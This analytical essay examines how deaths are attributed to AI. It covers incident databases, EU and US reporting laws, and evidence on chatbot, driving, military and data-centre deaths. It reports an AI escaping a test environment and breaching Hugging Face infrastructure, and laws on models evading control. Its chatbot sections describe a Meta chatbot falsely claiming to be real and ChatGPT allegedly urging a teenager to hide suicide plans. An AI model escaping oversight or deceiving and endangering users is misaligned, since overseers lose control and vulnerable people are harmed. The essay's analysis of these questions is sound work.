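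Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, describe a young woman who recovered well from a transplant but later returned to hospital, where doctors ran extensive tests, some unnecessary. During one test, a needle grazed her liver, and she later bled to death. Her death certificate listed the cause as cardiovascular. Makary and Daniel argue that official statistics miss many such deaths because most medical errors have no code. They estimate that errors kill 251,454 people a year in US hospitals, more than any cause except heart disease and cancer.

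Makary and Daniel got this figure by averaging the death rates in four earlier studies and multiplying the result by the 35.4 million US hospital admissions in 2013. The rates ranged from 0.38 to 1.13 per cent of admissions and averaged 0.71 per cent. The average gave a study of 795 admissions as much weight as one of 37 million patients. The smaller study had found 9 deaths, which Makary and Daniel scaled up to 400,201, so each death stood for more than 44,000.

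Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, point out that most of these studies were designed to measure harm and had no stated method for deciding whether it caused a death. Suppose a patient with failing organs gets a rash from an antibiotic to which he has a known allergy. A week after doctors change the drug, he dies of organ failure. The doctors could have avoided the error, but they probably couldn't have prevented his death. Counting his death as due to medical error is like counting a death as attributable to AI when it is only linked to AI.

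Scaling up the results caused further problems. Some of the studies covered only patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 or over. Makary and Daniel applied these studies' death rates to all admissions, about a tenth of which are for births. Confounding is another problem, because the patients most likely to suffer complications in hospital are often those already most likely to die.

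Other researchers have started from deaths instead of admissions. *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020) pooled eight studies in which doctors reviewed the records of 12,503 people who had died in hospital. The doctors judged 3.1 per cent of the deaths preventable (interval 2.2 to 4.1), which implies about 22,165 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Only about 7,150 of these would be among people otherwise expected to live more than three months.

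In the studies Makary and Daniel used, reviewers mostly judged whether the harm was preventable, then counted a death if the harm seemed to have contributed to it. In the later reviews, they counted a death only if they thought the chance that it could have been prevented was above 50 per cent. Under that rule, if 1,000 patients who died would each have had a 30 per cent chance of surviving with better care, reviewers would count none of the deaths, even though better care would have saved about 300 of the patients.

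Using death certificates, Sunshine, Meo and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Association of Adverse Effects of Medical Treatment With Mortality* that harm from treatment was the underlying cause of 5,180 US deaths in 2016. Only 8.5 per cent of such deaths were in the category most likely to represent error, such as a wrong dose. But treatment harm appeared somewhere on the certificate in 2.8 per cent of all deaths from 1980 to 2014. Applying these percentages to 2016 gives the first and fourth rows of this table.

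| Which deaths count | US deaths a year |
|---|---|
| A likely error is the underlying cause on the certificate | About 440 |
| Any harm from treatment is the underlying cause | 5,180 |
| Doctors judge a hospital death more likely than not preventable | About 22,000 |
| Harm from treatment appears anywhere on the certificate | About 77,000 |
| Harm from hospital care contributed, scaled up from small studies | About 251,000 |

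The top estimate is hard to believe, because it would mean that errors cause more than a third of the roughly 700,000 deaths in US hospitals each year. The estimate of 22,000 could be too low, because medical records often don't reveal a missed diagnosis and none of the eight pooled studies came from the United States. *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter* cites an estimate by Britain's National Health Service of about 11,000 avoidable deaths a year from safety incidents. The same rate per person would mean about 54,000 in the United States. The true US figure seems most likely to be in the tens of thousands.

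Even if the figure of 251,454 deaths were correct, "third leading cause" would be misleading, because the official ranking already includes these deaths under heart disease, cancer and other conditions. Shojania and Dixon-Woods note that diabetes could rank first by the same reasoning, because it contributes to so many deaths from heart disease, stroke and kidney failure. *The Inverted Circuit*, a September 2026 article on Canadian health governance, still repeats the third-place claim.

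### Technologies with many uses

Attribution is even harder for a general-purpose technology such as electricity, because deaths involving it, like those involving AI, are spread across the GBD's categories. For example, faulty wiring starts house fires, and smoke from power stations contributes to heart and lung disease. Anyone who wanted a total would have to identify these deaths and decide how much difference electricity made to each.

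The deaths that electricity prevents are even harder to count. A premature baby who survives in an electric incubator has no death certificate, so a table of deaths does not record the rescue. Estimating how many such babies there are requires a comparison with a world without electricity, which nobody can describe in any detail. The comparison is easier for a nuclear reactor, because one can reasonably imagine a coal or gas plant in its place.

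A net count is the right count for deciding whether to use a technology at all. It is a poor guide to making the technology safer, because large benefits can hide deaths that were easy to prevent. Chernobyl's reactors may have saved lives by replacing coal, but their faulty design still needed fixing. A net count can also hide who bears the harm, as when a power station's neighbours breathe smoke so that people elsewhere can have electricity.

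## How databases and laws define a death caused by AI

Death certificates have no code for AI, so anyone counting the deaths it causes has to use other records. Most of these are collections of news stories, though a few laws require companies to report deaths to a regulator. Each collection and law has its own rule for attributing a death to AI, so a death can count under one and not another.

### Three definitions of AI harm

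The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which "an AI system is implicated". Atherton and McGregor (2026) narrow this definition in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* by telling editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system. This but-for test excludes a crash in which driving software was running but made no difference. The system doesn't have to be the main cause, and misuse counts as well as malfunction.

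Editors apply the test to what a source alleges and don't investigate the death themselves, so the database records deaths that somebody has credibly claimed to be AI-attributable. The words "in substantially the same way" also make the test easier to pass. Suppose a gunman asks a chatbot to suggest a crowded street and would otherwise have picked a different one himself. The deaths qualify because different people would have died without the chatbot, even though the toll might have been just as high.

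The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a broader definition. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The definition has no but-for test and doesn't say how indirect the link can be. Because it includes "development", its wording also covers deaths caused by smoke from a power station that supplies a data centre where a model is being trained, even if the model itself harms no one.

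A framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, would exclude the smoke. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires the harm to be "directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system. The system need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that removing the system or changing its behaviour would have prevented. The paper gives the example of a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017. Staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check, so the crash doesn't count as an AI harm even though the train used AI. The Tempe death does count, because the Uber car's software struggled to classify a jaywalking pedestrian.

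The "or" in that test allows a crash to be compared with what would have happened if the same car had better software, or if the car had none. These comparisons can give different answers for a crash like the one in Tempe. Under CSET's wording, a death counts if either comparison shows a difference, so the test includes more deaths than the comparison without the software would on its own.

A tally also needs a definition of AI, which CSET leaves to its users. Hoffmann and Frase mention the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and involved what they call an algorithmic system. Even if two researchers agreed about what caused the crashes, one who counts all automated control software as AI could include those deaths, while one who counts only systems that learn from data would leave them out.

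### Why incident counts are not death rates

Databases built from press reports count reported incidents, so their totals are a poor substitute for the number of deaths. By June 2023 the AI Incident Database held more than 2,500 reports about some 540 incidents, according to Hoffmann and Frase. Editors attach later articles and lawsuits to the existing incident, so heavy coverage of one death doesn't inflate the number of incidents. But a crash that kills five people counts as one incident, as does a wrongful arrest. Editors may also record a campaign and an event within it as separate incidents.

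The OECD monitor uses software for nearly all of this work. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards (where harm is only possible) and unrelated news. If an event's articles fall into different categories, it gets the most common one. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says later ones are likely to be "misclassified as a separate event". A suicide covered in the news when the family sues, at the trial and at the verdict could therefore appear three times. The methodology page gives the average number of incidents and hazards per day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

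To turn a count into a rate, researchers need to know how many people used the system and what share of deaths the press reported. Suppose newspapers link 10 deaths to a chatbot with 500 million users and 2 deaths to one with 5 million. The first has five times as many reported deaths, but the second has 20 times as many per user. If the press reported half of the deaths linked to the first chatbot and a tenth of those linked to the second, each would have 20 deaths in total, and the second would have 100 times as many per user. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible figure for exposure.

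Some harms are more likely to be recorded than others. In March 2023, more than 99 per cent of the reports in the AI Incident Database were in English, and Hoffmann and Frase think the database probably overrepresents newsworthy harms. The type of death must also affect coverage. If someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the family may find the messages, but if someone dies of a missed tumour, the family may never learn that software read the scan. A database could therefore contain more suicides than diagnostic errors even if the errors killed more people.

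The AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, both showed incidents rising steeply, but their totals were very different. Hoffmann and Frase attribute the gap to different definitions and collection methods. The rise is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more use of AI, more dangerous systems or more interest from journalists.

### The European Union's reporting rules

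The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, including the death of a single person. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring, lending and medicine, must report a death within 10 days of learning of the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies a but-for test of causation to the harm "in its concrete form", and a probable link is enough. A death can therefore count even if the person would have died anyway in another way or at another time, as it can under the AI Incident Database's guide.

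In one of the Commission's examples of indirect causation, an AI system misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis. In another, software classifies a patient as low risk and the doctor misses a condition that would "otherwise" have been easy to identify. The AI still counts as an indirect cause even though the doctor made the decision, and the comparison is with a doctor who would have found the illness without the software. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, treats the but-for test as the definition of direct causation only. The draft seems to apply it to indirect causation as well, which makes more sense, because otherwise there would be no clear limit on how remote an indirect cause could be.

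The guidance excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. How many incidents this excludes depends on what counts as unexpected. A doctor who accepts the software's answer without looking at the scan has made a mistake, but people's tendency to trust automation is well known, so a provider would struggle to call the mistake unexpected. EU medical device law is more explicit because its definition of an incident includes user errors caused by a device's ergonomic features.

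If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, as diagnostic software often is, the AI Act's incident-reporting rules require providers to report only violations of fundamental rights. Deaths fall under the separate rules for medical devices. This spares companies from reporting the same death twice, but reports under the AI Act will miss many deaths of the kind that its guidance uses to explain indirect causation.

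The rules for high-risk systems are also not fully in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives new dates of December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter as postponed. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty will probably have little effect until those rules apply.

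A separate duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. This matters for chatbots because they usually aren't high-risk systems. Under the code of practice for these models, companies report a death within 10 days if they reasonably suspect that the model caused it, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what reports must contain, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. If every company reported carefully, regulators would have much better evidence than newspapers do about whether each death was attributable to AI.

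### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models and has a much higher threshold. It mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

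A chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate suicides would never reach the threshold, because the deaths must come from a "single incident". Uppsala's threshold of 25 civilians is less strict in this respect, because it applies to a whole year's killings. As an exception to its threshold, California requires developers to report even a single death if it was caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

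The law's causal wording is looser than its threshold. A model can contribute materially to an attack that would have happened anyway, so the law can include deaths that fail the but-for test. The effect of human involvement depends on the kind of incident. Deaths can still count when a person releases a weapon built with the model's help, but a murder or cyberattack falls outside the second category if a human meaningfully supervised the model.

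The law also excludes risks from information that people could get in a substantially similar form from public sources other than an AI model. In effect, this compares an attack planned with a model to one planned with a library and a search engine. The comparison is sensible, but it can miss the help a model gives by assembling and explaining facts. If the facts were public but scattered across hundreds of technical papers, an attacker might have failed without that help.

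New York's RAISE Act originally had a more detailed rule for harm inflicted by someone other than the developer. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered 100 or more deaths or serious injuries that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. Amendments have since brought the act much closer to California's law. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

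### Three hypothetical cases

In the first case, a man with depression talks to a general-purpose chatbot for months. It agrees with him that his situation is hopeless, and he kills himself. In the second, diagnostic software wrongly reports that a scan is clear. The doctor accepts the result, and the patient dies of a cancer that was treatable at the time of the scan. In the third, a man plans an attack with a model's help and kills 12 people.

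| Definition | Suicide after chatbot use | Wrong AI diagnosis | Attack planned with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes, if a source credibly alleges that the chatbot made a difference | Yes, if someone reports it publicly | Yes, if the attack would probably have gone differently |
| OECD monitor | Yes, if it reaches the news | Yes, if it reaches the news | Yes, if it reaches the news |
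| CSET framework | Only if he would have lived without the chatbot or with better replies | Yes, if the doctor would otherwise have found the cancer | Only if the deaths depended on the model's help |
| EU rule for high-risk systems | Usually not, because the chatbot isn't high-risk | Not if the software is a medical device | Usually not, because the model isn't high-risk |
| EU rule for general-purpose models | Yes, on reasonable suspicion, if the model is covered | Only if the software uses a covered model | Yes, on reasonable suspicion, if the model is covered |
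| California's SB 53 | No | No | No, because too few people died |

The suicide is the hardest case to classify under a but-for test. Nobody can observe what the man would have done without the chatbot, and he was depressed before he started using it. An editor at the AI Incident Database can include the death based on a credible allegation, but someone applying CSET's framework strictly would need a reason to think he would have lived without the chatbot.

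For the diagnosis, the baseline could be the same doctor working without software. But if the hospital bought the software because it had too few doctors to read every scan, the scan might not have been read in time without it. The software's mistake would then be a but-for cause of the death compared with correct software, but not compared with no software.

The attack would qualify in California if it killed 60 people instead of 12 and took one of the three forms in the law. Expert-level help in making a biological weapon would be enough if the information wasn't publicly accessible in a similar form. If the attacker used ordinary explosives and remained in control of the model throughout, the 60 deaths would not qualify, however much the model had helped. CSET's framework doesn't restrict the type of weapon, and CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* lists misuse among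 the mechanisms by which AI causes harm.

### Early warning, comparability and liability

The main argument for broad definitions is that they help people notice a danger early. The AI Incident Database describes its first thousand reports as "intentionally broad", and aims to help developers avoid repeating past harms. For that purpose, leaving out a real danger is usually worse than including a doubtful case, which researchers can remove later. Causes also take time to establish. A company that must report a death within 10 days can say its chatbot was involved long before anyone can say whether the person would have lived without it.

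Near misses are useful for the same reason. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident and lists finding new risks as one use of incident reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A count of deaths would not include that break-in, but OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's regulators. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were.

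Broad rules also have drawbacks. The Commission's draft says that reporting only serious incidents serves as a filter, because authorities could otherwise receive many reports that need no action. A broad definition also leaves more to individual judgement, which makes totals from different databases hard to compare. Hoffmann and Frase found that death was the harm their annotators identified most consistently, but people can agree that someone died and still disagree about whether the AI system made a difference.

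Fairness is a better reason for narrow rules when the result is a fine or damages. It would be unfair to punish a company because a murderer asked its chatbot for directions that any map would have given. California's exclusion of public information and New York's original rule about other people's actions both protect developers from this kind of liability. But reporting rules can be broader than liability rules. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that "implicated" does not mean a developer broke the law, and a regulator can ask for a report of a death without deciding that anyone is to blame.

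Regulators could therefore collect reports broadly and record the facts needed to apply narrower definitions, such as whether the system contributed, what would probably have happened without it, and whether someone deliberately caused the death. De Waal's famine dataset similarly lists causes separately from political intent. Often no one will be able to say with confidence what would have happened without the system, so the form should allow "unknown" as an answer. Otherwise, researchers would have to treat every doubtful death as either attributable to AI or unrelated to it.

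## Deaths linked to AI so far

People have linked deaths to AI in four main areas: chatbots, driving software, military targeting and pollution from data centres. The evidence differs so much between them that a single total would mean little. Counts of chatbot deaths rely on news reports and lawsuits, counts of road deaths on crash reports, and estimates of pollution deaths on a computer model. Outsiders lack the records needed to count deaths linked to military targeting.

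### Deaths linked to chatbots

Cases in news reports and court papers up to November 2026 add up to at least 41 deaths.

| Kind of death | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Suicide | 18 |
| Killing by a chatbot user, proven or alleged | 19 |
| Other (a fall, an overdose, a seizure and a police shooting) | 4 |

The killings include eight at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, so leaving out that shooting cuts the total by a fifth, to 33. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the posts didn't show a credible or imminent plan. If a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, the deaths are attributable to OpenAI's decision, but that wouldn't make them attributable to ChatGPT, because without the chatbot the company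 would have had no posts to report and the shooting might have happened anyway.

In several of the other killings, the user seems to have asked for information that is easy to find elsewhere. Police in Seoul allege that a woman charged with murdering two men had asked ChatGPT whether mixing drugs and alcohol could kill someone. If a search engine would have given her the same information, the deaths fail the but-for test. Police look for chat logs as evidence of intent, so a murder can be listed as a chatbot death even if the chatbot made no difference.

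Two of the four deaths in the last row have a much clearer causal chain. A 76-year-old man in New Jersey died after falling on his way to catch a train. He was going to meet a woman who was actually a Meta chatbot, which had repeatedly told him it was real and given him an address. He almost certainly wouldn't have made the trip without the chatbot, so his death passes the but-for test, even though a fall is an unlikely result of a conversation.

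The other is the subject of Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. By the end of the schedule she was taking none, and she died of a seizure. We can attribute this death to AI only if we think she would otherwise have kept taking enough medicine to prevent the seizure. She had raised the idea of a lower dose because she felt the drug slowed her thinking. But a doctor would probably have reduced it more carefully or advised against it, so the case for attribution looks fairly strong if the allegations are true.

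### The lawsuits and the companies' defence

According to Frances and Pierre (2026), there were at least 10 lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI companion app, by the end of 2025. The lawsuits concerned six adults and four minors. Seven of these ten people had died by suicide.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints before adding four more in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day. The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of deaths, because many plaintiffs allege harms other than death. Only one of the three new suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced that week is about a death, that of 15-year-old Mathias Habib.

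The companies' fullest public defence on causation is in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It argues that he had been suicidal for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got information about suicide from other sources, including another AI platform. Futurism reports that the company also blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT".

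The argument about misuse concerns blame, since a death can depend on a product even if the person misused it. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out causation either. In Rothman's model, they and the chatbot could be components of the same sufficient cause, just as ice and poor balance can together cause a fall. The availability of other sources bears most directly on the but-for test, because it suggests that he would have gotten the information anyway.

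But the family's case also concerns the advice ChatGPT gave Raine. According to the lawsuit, he wrote that he wanted his family to find evidence of his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. If that is right, and if his parents would have found the evidence and acted, the chatbot removed a chance for him to survive. Another website with the same information about suicide wouldn't have done that. This looks like the most promising way to attribute such deaths to AI, because it identifies a specific event that would have gone differently without the chatbot.

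Google's response to a lawsuit over the suicide of Jonathan Gavalas is similar to OpenAI's. Google says its Gemini chatbot told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Such referrals are evidence that the safeguards worked some of the time, but they don't show what effect the other replies had.

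In the main rulings so far, courts have not decided whether AI caused a death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a wrongful-death claim over a 14-year-old's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). At that stage a judge considers only whether the claim would succeed if the allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard the evidence.

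A man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT affirmed his delusions about her. A federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the deaths merely because a similar one was under way in state court (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together suits from several counties, which Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says share common questions of law and fact. Bringing the suits together makes the litigation more efficient but doesn't settle any of those questions.

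Some defences could succeed without a court deciding what caused the death. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The dispute also covers free speech, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Even if OpenAI wins on either ground, the deaths could still be AI-attributable. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims in such suits will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

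### The suicide base rate

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among a billion chatbot users, that rate implies about 90,000 suicides a year, or nearly 250 a day, even if chatbots have no effect. The real number depends on users' ages and countries, but it is certainly large.

Chatbot use before a suicide therefore proves very little. If half of those 90,000 people had used a chatbot in their last week, there would be 45,000 suicides a year shortly after chatbot use, even if chatbots caused none of them. Conversations about suicide are stronger evidence, but people who are thinking about suicide may mention it to a chatbot as they might to a friend or in a diary. If a tenth of the 90,000 did so, their families would find 9,000 distressing chat logs a year, even if chatbots had no effect on the number of deaths.

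By comparison, the public record contains 18 suicides over more than three years. That is far too few to be a full count of suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and the record doesn't show how many of those suicides the chatbots caused. It mostly reflects which families found the logs and made them public.

The same 90,000 could also hide a real effect in either direction. Suppose chatbots drove 2,000 users to suicide each year and talked 3,000 others out of it. The total would be 89,000 instead of 90,000, a difference that ordinary changes in the suicide rate could easily hide. Reporters would hear about some of the 2,000 but almost never about the 3,000, because a prevented suicide gives no family a reason to sue. If the numbers were reversed, the total would be 91,000, and the news coverage might look much the same.

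OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to identify which ChatGPT users will die by suicide. In 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, expressed suicidal thoughts or plans in a given week. That implies about 800 million weekly users. At the world suicide rate, roughly 1,400 of them would die by suicide each week. Even if all 1,400 were among the 1.2 million, fewer than one in 800 of that group would die by suicide that week.

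### How to find an effect on suicide

Researchers could link chatbot companies' records to death registers, with strict privacy protections. They could then compare users who died with users of the same age, sex and country who didn't, to check whether those who died had used chatbots more or received different replies. This would be much better than collecting news stories, but distress would still confound the result.

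Comparing each person's chatbot use just before death with their own earlier use would remove some of that confounding, mainly from traits that stay the same, such as a family history of depression. A divorce or a relapse could still explain both unusually heavy use just before a death and the death itself.

Sudden changes to a chatbot offer better evidence. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended chats in November 2025. Researchers could check whether suicide attempts then changed among teenagers who had used the app, compared with similar teenagers who hadn't. They would need to identify the users, because a change among a small group would barely show up in national statistics. Some teenagers would also have moved to other chatbots, which would make the effect look smaller.

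The best test would be a randomised trial in which a company gave two groups of users different safeguards, neither of which it knew to be better, and compared the number of deaths. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference at a death rate of 9 per 100,000, it would need roughly 20 million people in each group for a year. A university couldn't recruit that many people, but a company with 800 million users could. A trial limited to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts could be much smaller, because their death rate would be higher. Such a trial would show which safeguard saves more lives, but not whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent, because both groups would use one.

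### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Most deaths linked to driving software involve driver-assistance systems, which require a human to keep watching the road. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. Attributing those deaths to AI would require knowing what the drivers would have done without Autopilot. A driver who looked at a phone because the car was steering might otherwise have watched the road, but one who fell asleep might have crashed sooner without Autopilot.

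The net effect of driver assistance on deaths is hard to count because people choose when to switch it on. Suppose they use it only on motorways, where deaths per mile are half the average for all roads. If the software made motorway driving 30 per cent more dangerous, the death rate with it switched on would still be 35 per cent below that average. A fair comparison would use similar drivers and cars on the same roads, with and without the software.

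The evidence is better for driverless cars, especially those of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the main studies of crash rates. Over 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80 per cent fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police than human drivers would have had. They later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Kusano works for Waymo, which is a reason for some caution.

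*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which also found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than among human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was limited to newer cars with modern safety features, so the choice of baseline matters little here. However, liability claims are closer to a count of crashes blamed on the car than of all the crashes it was in.

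*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars. This comparison needs no mileage figures and can include every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash less often. One type's share of crashes may shrink because other types have become more common.

All these studies mainly cover injuries and damage, because deaths are too rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US death rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the human rate, there would be about 2.7 deaths over that distance, with a 7 per cent chance of none. Even if Waymo's cars had no deaths, that would be only moderate evidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers do over the same distance.

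At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a Waymo car. In San Francisco in January, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo. In Tempe in September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a turn, and another car then struck him. Both deaths are AI-linked, but neither looks AI-attributable, because a human driver could easily have been stopped or slowing in the same place.

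Comparing such a count with the national rate would also be unfair to Waymo. The national rate is an exclusive count, so a three-car collision that kills one person adds one death, while separate tallies for each car would add up to three. A fairer comparison for Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes is how often human-driven cars are involved in them, including when someone else hits them.

If Waymo's cars reduce deaths by the same 80 per cent as injury crashes, which is untested, they would have about 0.5 deaths over 200 million miles instead of 2.7, a net saving of roughly two lives. The saving is small because 200 million miles is less than one ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. The same reduction on every US road would save about 34,000 lives a year, but Waymo has driven mostly in a few cities, and many deaths occur on fast rural roads.

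Incident databases are less useful for counting deaths. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides automated-vehicle incidents by miles driven in California and gets 1.67 per million miles. Human drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the two figures aren't comparable because the incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles come from California alone. The number of incidents was roughly flat over time and the rate per mile seemed to fall, though neither trend was statistically significant.

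### AI-assisted targeting in war

The best-known reports of AI-assisted targeting come from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said commanders had allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently.

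We can't calculate a death toll from these figures. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly marked, but not everyone on the list died, and most civilians killed in a strike wouldn't have been on it. Neither the health ministry's count nor the household survey records how the army chose its targets, so we can't say how many of the roughly 75,000 violent deaths the survey estimates are linked to AI.

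If the officers' account is accurate, several parties could have caused the same death. Suppose the software correctly identifies a junior militant, an officer approves the strike, and a bomb kills him and 15 neighbours. The neighbours might have lived if the software hadn't picked him, if the officer had refused, or if the commander had set a lower limit on civilian deaths. Under the but-for test, the software, the officer, the commander and the state that ordered the campaign all caused the deaths. A count of deaths from software errors would exclude the neighbours, because the software identified the militant correctly.

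The number of deaths attributable to targeting software depends on how the army would have fought without it. In a hypothetical war, human analysts can find 500 targets, and strikes on them would kill 2,000 people. With the software, the army finds 2,000 targets and kills 6,000 people. If the software helped select every target, all 6,000 deaths are AI-linked, and the 4,000 additional deaths are AI-attributable. But if the army would otherwise have shelled whole districts and killed 7,000 people, the software prevented 1,000 deaths. Armies that use such systems tend to emphasise the comparison with shelling, while their critics emphasise the comparison with human analysts. Deciding between the two would take evidence about the army's plans and its earlier wars.

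Software can also help a weapon reach a target that a person has chosen. In Ukraine, some drones can stay locked on a target after jamming cuts the operator's radio link. If the drone would otherwise have missed, the death passes the but-for test, unless the operator would have succeeded with a second drone. The operator still chose whom to attack, so a court or historian would have little reason to attribute the death to the software rather than the operator.

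### Pollution from data centres

Data centres add to air pollution, mainly through the power stations that supply them. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*, estimates that pollution from US data centres caused 433 deaths in 2023 (range 320 to 546). It projects 705 deaths in 2028 if data centres grow slowly and 1,262 if they grow quickly. Nobody can identify the people who died, and their death certificates would list ordinary diseases.

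Han and colleagues assigned data centres a share of each region's power-station emissions equal to the share of the region's electricity they used. They then used a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency to estimate where the pollution would spread and how many people it would kill. They attributed 401 of the 433 deaths to power stations and the other 32 to diesel backup generators, which they assumed emit 10 per cent of what their permits allow.

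The range of 320 to 546 deaths understates the uncertainty. It comes mainly from using two response curves for the health effects of particles, and 433 is the midpoint. It leaves out errors in the emissions data, which assume the regulations in force in May 2018. Estimates of deaths from fossil-fuel pollution vary by a factor of ten for similar reasons, so these numbers are better read as hundreds of deaths than as exactly 433.

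The estimate also covers all data centres, including those that store photographs and process bank payments. To estimate the deaths linked to AI, we would need to know its share of the data centres' electricity use. If that share was a tenth in 2023, AI would account for about 43 deaths in that year alone, slightly more than all 41 chatbot deaths on the public record. If it was a quarter, AI would account for about 108. The model covers only the contiguous United States and leaves out pollution from making chips and servers, so the worldwide total would be higher.

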